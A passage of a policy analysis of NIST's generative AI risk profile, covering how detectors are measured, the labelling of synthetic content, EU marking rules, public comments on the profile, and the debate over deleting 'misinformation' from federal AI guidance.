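The detector classifies 95% of the images correctly, but only 190 of its 680 flags, or 28%, are correct. A newspaper that rejected every flagged picture would throw away 490 genuine ones to stop 190 fakes. There are so many more genuine images than fakes that the small share wrongly flagged outnumbers the fakes caught. Overall accuracy is a poor guide, since a detector that passed every image would catch no fakes and still be right 98% of the time.

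The result depends heavily on where the newspaper uses the detector. In a folder of pictures that readers had already reported as suspicious, half of the images might be synthetic. If so, about 95% of the same detector's flags would be right. A drop of 45 to 50% could mean that the detector caught only about half of the 200 fakes in the original example. If the false alarms stayed the same, only 17% of its flags would then be right.

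MS-2.7-005 does not set an acceptable error rate or mention the share of content that is synthetic, which organisations need to know to work out how many flags to believe. NIST's later review notes that some researchers prefer to fix a very low false positive rate, such as 0.01%, and report how many synthetic items the detector still catches. At that rate, the newspaper's detector would wrongly flag about one genuine image a month. If it caught only 60% of the fakes, it would miss 80 of them, but staff could take its flags seriously.

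The 490 false alarms may be tolerable if a flag only prompts an editor to take a second look, but they are much harder to justify if it counts as proof. Schools have wrongly accused students of cheating based on the results of text detectors, which have been more likely to misclassify English written by non-native speakers.

### What readers make of a label

Suppose the fact-checker finds the watermark and the platform labels the post. Readers may notice the label, believe it or ignore it. The profile treats their response mostly as a subject for research. It suggests surveying users about authenticity and their understanding of labels (MS-2.7-003) and studying how they might act on what they see (MS-3.3-002). The action on telling people when an organisation uses generative AI (MP-5.1-003) doesn't have the Information Integrity tag.

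Choosing the label's wording is hard because the same picture can be harmless or deceptive. "Made with AI" is accurate on both the film poster and the fake news post, but on the post it omits the important fact that no bridge has fallen. "Deceptive" fits the post but not the film poster. Heron's metadata and watermark can't show which label fits, because Heron added them before anyone misused the picture. Readers may also take "made with AI" to mean "false" and distrust an accurate diagram that a model drew.

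One study in NIST's review found that provenance information lowered people's trust in manipulated media, as intended. But when the information appeared as incomplete or falsified, people trusted even honest content less than if they had seen no provenance information. If platforms kept stripping metadata and also marked its absence, they could therefore make people doubt many genuine photographs, adding to the loss of trust in true evidence that NIST wants to prevent. Other early research suggests that the story a post tells matters more to people than its label.

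### Where marking is now compulsory

NIST's suggested actions are voluntary, but the European Union now requires some of the same steps. Since 2 August 2026, companies there that make or use AI have had to label synthetic content that looks authentic (Constantin, *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*, 2026; Euronews, *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU for companies*, 2026). BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* gives the date as 2 December 2026, which may be a later deadline for systems already on the market.

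Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to mark the output so that software can recognise it, and companies that use the systems to make deepfakes to tell the audience. The marking requirement covers text, which is the hardest kind of content to mark. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic set out in August 2026 how it would mark text from its Claude models, and that experts rejected claims that watermarking makes AI writing worse. NIST had warned in 2024 that some text watermarks might do so.

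In the bridge example, the EU's rules would require Heron to mark its picture. They would not cover someone who posted a real photograph of a bridge collapse from ten years ago as if it were today's news.

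## Outside assessments and the order to remove misinformation

NIST released the draft profile on 29 April 2024 along with three other drafts, and published a request for comments in the Federal Register (2024) on 7 May. NIST lists Amazon, the American Bankers Association, music industry groups and Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, among those who replied. SIIA (2024), a trade association for nearly 400 information businesses, focused its reply on the profile and on NIST's plan for international AI standards.

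The Center for American Progress (2024), a left-leaning think tank, had asked NIST in February, before there was a draft, to prioritize the risks that generative AI poses to elections, because so many were being held that year. NIST partly met this request with GV-1.3-006, which covers "impacts on democratic processes", but none of the 212 actions mentions elections. NetChoice (2024), an internet trade association that campaigns for free expression, sent NIST comments on AI safety in September 2024, too late to affect the profile.

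### Can anyone check the actions?

The Center for American Progress also wanted NIST to set out requirements for companies that develop or deploy AI models. NIST published suggestions instead, and some are much easier to check than others.

An auditor visiting Heron, the invented image service from the bridge example, could read its contracts to see whether they let Heron evaluate its suppliers' AI (GV-6.1-006). She could also ask for the error rates Heron measured for its watermark (MS-2.7-005), although NIST gives no figure to compare them with. But she would struggle to fail Heron on MS-1.1-001, because even a company that kept a spreadsheet of file names could claim to meet it. The action reads in full: "Employ methods to trace the origin and modifications of digital content."

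NIST has an action on setting minimum thresholds that a system must meet before release (GV-1.3-002), but tagged it for weapons information, confabulation and dangerous content, not for information integrity. A team working through the Information Integrity tag would therefore find the action on planning how to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk, but not the action on setting thresholds for what is acceptable.

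NIST also leaves unclear who should carry out each action, because it lists the relevant kinds of work only once for a whole table. The nine actions under MS-2.7 share one list of five kinds of work, including deployment and impact assessment, so Heron would have to decide for itself who measures the watermark's error rates. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations*, a database of more than 2,200 measures from 47 frameworks, classifies each measure by who carries it out, when, and against which risk.

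The draft had about twice as many actions, which made it even harder to work through. But shortening the list doesn't make each action more precise.

NIST has a reasonable defence. It designed the AI RMF to be "outcome-focused and non-prescriptive" and warns in it that the framework's actions are not a checklist. A chatbot that answers questions about voting needs stricter limits than a service that draws film posters, so a single error rate for both would make little sense. But NIST could have asked each organisation to choose and record its own limit for information integrity, as it did for confabulation.

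### One company and a society-wide harm

NIST acknowledges that some risks exist at the "ecosystem" level, beyond any one system or organisation. Its example of a risk that builds up slowly is the effect of disinformation on trust in public institutions. Yet GV-1.3-006 leaves individual organisations to reconsider their risk tolerance in light of such harms.

Suppose Heron makes 1% of the fake news pictures in circulation. If it stopped all misuse tomorrow, its own records would show complete success, but the other 99% would remain and people would probably trust photographs no more than before. Trust could also rise because of better journalism while Heron's safeguards got worse.

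Under the profile's action MS-1.1-009, an organisation documents the risks it cannot measure in numbers and explains why. The action applies to every generative AI risk, but its only tag is Information Integrity. It is an honest action, because NIST also admits in its appendix that gaps in measurement make it hard to estimate AI's long-term political and social effects. But it is also easy to complete, since Heron could write a paragraph on why nobody can measure its effect on public trust without changing anything.

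NIST partly addresses the problem by suggesting that organisations share information about negative impacts (GV-4.3-003) and work with outside researchers (MG-4.1-001). Companies that share information might spot a campaign that none of them could see alone. Sharing works less well for the loss of trust in true evidence. Under the definition in NIST's appendix, an AI incident requires an event or circumstance that leads to a harm such as injury, damage to infrastructure or a violation of rights. A slow loss of trust might count as harm to communities, but nobody could say which company's picture caused it.

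EPIC (2024) instead urged NIST to treat generative AI risks as extensions of the general risks in the AI RMF and of EPIC's own categories of harm, and to focus more on whom AI harms and how. This could make the task more manageable. For example, a bank can find out whether a cloned voice would fool its customers, even though it cannot work out how its chatbot affects democracy. However, this approach would make it easier to overlook harms spread thinly across millions of people.

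### Provenance and free expression

Public Knowledge (2024), a consumer advocacy group that works on technology policy, objected to the draft's advice on provenance. It argued that NIST had not adequately addressed the limits of tracking the origin of content, or the risks that tracking poses to privacy and free expression. It wanted the advice to include the limitations NIST described in its separate draft on synthetic content, and to point organisations towards broader solutions for information integrity.

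The final text addresses some of this. NIST suggests removing personal details from provenance data (MS-2.2-002), asking users what concerns them about provenance (MS-2.10-002) and documenting the limits of the data. A footnote refers readers to the report on synthetic content, which was not yet out. The provenance part of the appendix does not mention free expression. Elsewhere in the appendix, NIST lists "discouraging anonymous use" among governance tools but does not say when it would be appropriate.

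This omission is serious for a worker who anonymously reports a failed water plant. A provenance system that records who made each post, and when, could expose her to her employer even though it never judges whether the post is true. That risk can discourage people from speaking.

Other commenters treated provenance as only part of the problem. Hugging Face (2024), which runs a platform for sharing AI models, listed data provenance and information integrity separately in its recommendations. Separating them seems better, because the provenance actions offer little to an organisation mainly worried about wrong answers.

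### Who uses the profile

The clearest sign of adoption is the profile's inclusion in catalogues of controls, which companies use to track several sets of rules and guidance at once. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) matches the profile to the controls in one such catalogue, so a company that already uses the catalogue can look up which of its controls correspond to NIST's guidance. The mapping is dated 27 March 2026, eight months after the White House told NIST to revise the AI RMF, so its publishers evidently still expected people to use the profile.

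A mapping makes the profile easier to adopt, but it is weak evidence that anyone behaves differently. A company might find that its ordinary record-keeping control corresponds to MS-2.8-003, on keeping a tamper-proof history of content, and mark that action as complete without signing any images.

NIST wrote in the AI RMF that using the framework would not by itself create the right incentives, and that these depend on commitment from senior management. It left evaluating the framework's effectiveness to future work, and encouraged organisations to judge for themselves whether it had helped.

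Contracts could provide some of the missing incentive. GV-6.1-004 covers contracts that set out a supplier's provenance duties. If a newspaper's contract required Heron to sign every image, Heron would have a legal duty to the newspaper, even though NIST's suggestion remained voluntary. Large customers have more power than small ones to demand such terms, and contracts don't help when a supplier's customers would rather not know where its pictures come from. State laws can also give such guidance more force by offering a legal defence to companies that follow it, in which case changes to NIST's wording would matter legally as well as technically.

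### Two presidents and two vocabularies

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to an encyclopedia article titled *AI Action Plan*. The revocation did not withdraw the profile NIST had written to carry out that order, and NIST still listed the profile on its website in June 2026. The AI RMF was less vulnerable to the revocation because Congress had called for it in a statute.

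The White House released *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. In a March 2026 slide presentation, NIST (2026) counts more than 90 recommended policy actions in the plan, over 25 of which name NIST. One is to revise the AI RMF "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". Another is to consider turning NIST's deepfake evaluations into a formal guideline, so the plan leaves room for NIST to keep working on fake content.

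The plan's items are recommendations, but NIST treats the revision as an assignment. NIST's *Executive Summary*, a web page that reproduces the opening of the AI RMF, carries a notice that the White House "tasked" the agency with revising the framework. In March 2026 NIST listed a revised AI RMF among its future products, and in August the notice still described the new version as in progress.

The vocabulary changed again on 29 September 2026, when an order directed federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". NIST's main web page on AI is now titled *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017). NIST modified the page on 30 September but kept its original publication date, and the AI Risk Management Framework still has its old name there. On 9 November, NIST (2026) announced a draft "SI Report" on attacks against machine learning systems, numbered SP 2400-102,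 although an earlier edition was in the AI 100 series. A revised profile might also appear under a new name and number.

As of December 2026, the January 2023 framework and the July 2024 profile still appear to be current. A revision of the framework is under way, but there is no sign of a replacement for the profile.

### Should NIST name misinformation at all?

The case for removing the word "misinformation" rests on who decides what it covers. NIST suggests checking a model's output for "potential misinformation", and some claims are easy to check, such as the closing time of a polling station. But economists disagree about whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment, and a cautious company might have its chatbot give only the answer that officials prefer. Nobody has to follow NIST's guidance, but a company that sells to the government or fears regulation has a reason to. The government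 could then influence what private companies let people read without banning anything. And when experts turn out to be wrong, a filter built on their earlier view would block the correct answer.

A company's attempt to prevent one harm can also produce falsehoods. A George Mason University article (2025) describes how Google tried to avoid bias and promote diversity in its Gemini model, which then produced historically false output. The article treats the episode as fairly harmless in itself, but as a warning about relying on flawed systems for important decisions. The episode supports the plan's objection to diversity guidance more directly than its objection to the word "misinformation", since Google was not trying to filter out false claims.

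The same article describes parts of the Action Plan as meant to remove falsity as well as bias from the government's own AI systems. So the administration also expects officials to judge whether AI output is true, at least when the government is the customer. That differs from advising everyone else on what to suppress, because any buyer can insist on accurate products.

The plan's instruction that NIST evaluate Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" is harder to reconcile with the case for removal. NIST's March presentation lists a finding that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek advance the party's narratives. Exposing a foreign government's influence may protect free speech, as supporters of removal could reply, but it requires NIST to judge political content, and officials could abuse that power too.

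Defenders of keeping the word can argue that the harm doesn't depend on what NIST calls it. The experiments on persuasion and conspiracy theories would have had the same results whatever term NIST used. Organisations also need a name for the problem if they are going to assign staff to it. Defenders can add that most of the actions tagged for information integrity don't require anyone to decide what is true. Heron can sign a picture of a collapsed bridge without knowing whether any bridge has collapsed. This is a good answer to the fear that NIST is telling companies what to believe, but not to Public Knowledge's concern about tracking speakers.

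### What deletion would change

The effect of the instruction depends on which document NIST edits. If NIST edits only the AI RMF, it has no references to misinformation to remove, because the text contains neither "misinformation" nor "disinformation". The text doesn't contain "climate change" either, although NIST mentions the effect of computing on the environment. Of the three subjects in the instruction, only diversity, equity and inclusion appears by name, in the heading of GOVERN 3 and in a list of experts in an appendix.

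There would be something to remove if the instruction also covered the profile, whose full title begins with the framework's name and which NIST describes as the framework's companion. Perhaps the plan's drafters meant the whole family of documents, or perhaps they did not check. NIST seems to read the instruction narrowly. Its presentation quotes the instruction as referring to the "AI Risk Management Framework", but its website notice refers to "the NIST AI RMF (1.0)".

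If NIST did remove the word from the profile, it would have to edit three of the 212 actions.

| Action | What it covers now | What would be left |
|---|---|---|
| MP-5.1-002 | Ranking harms such as misinformation, disinformation, deepfakes and tampered content | The same, without misinformation |
| MS-1.1-002 | Tools that check provenance and signatures, and that find patterns of misinformation or manipulation | The same, but only patterns of manipulation |
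| MG-2.2-005 | Checking output for harmful content, potential misinformation, weapons information and sexual images made without consent | Checks for the other three |

The change to MG-2.2-005 is the most significant, because a company following it would no longer be advised to check its model's output for misinformation. NIST would also have to edit the definition of the risk and two sentences in section 2.8. One of those sentences uses "misinformation" as the name for "false, inaccurate, or misleading content," so NIST could delete the name and leave the description.

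Deleting the word "misinformation" would do little for anyone worried about censorship. The action that most directly restricts what a model can say is MG-3.2-005, which covers filters that stop it generating "false" content, among other things. It doesn't use the word, so it would remain. So would MG-3.2-008, on having human moderators review content in line with "socio-cultural norms", which leaves at least as much room for a moderator's opinions. MP-5.1-002 would lose the word, even though it only involves listing possible harms and working out whether provenance would help.

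NIST could go further and remove information integrity as a risk. Of the 73 actions with that tag, 49 are also tagged with at least one other risk and could stay where they are. The other 24 have only that tag, and they include some of the most useful actions. Fact-checking and the comparison with known correct answers would fit well under confabulation. The provenance actions, such as measuring a watermark's error rates, would be harder to place, and an organisation that selects actions by risk might no longer find them.

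A narrower edit would answer more of the objection with fewer drawbacks. In MG-2.2-005, NIST could replace "potential misinformation" with factual errors that the organisation can check against a named record, such as an official list of polling stations. Heron's competitors and the local newspaper would still have a reason to test their chatbots' answers about voting, and nobody would have to judge claims about the minimum wage. NIST would need to make the same change to "false" in MG-3.2-005, which the Action Plan's wording does not cover.
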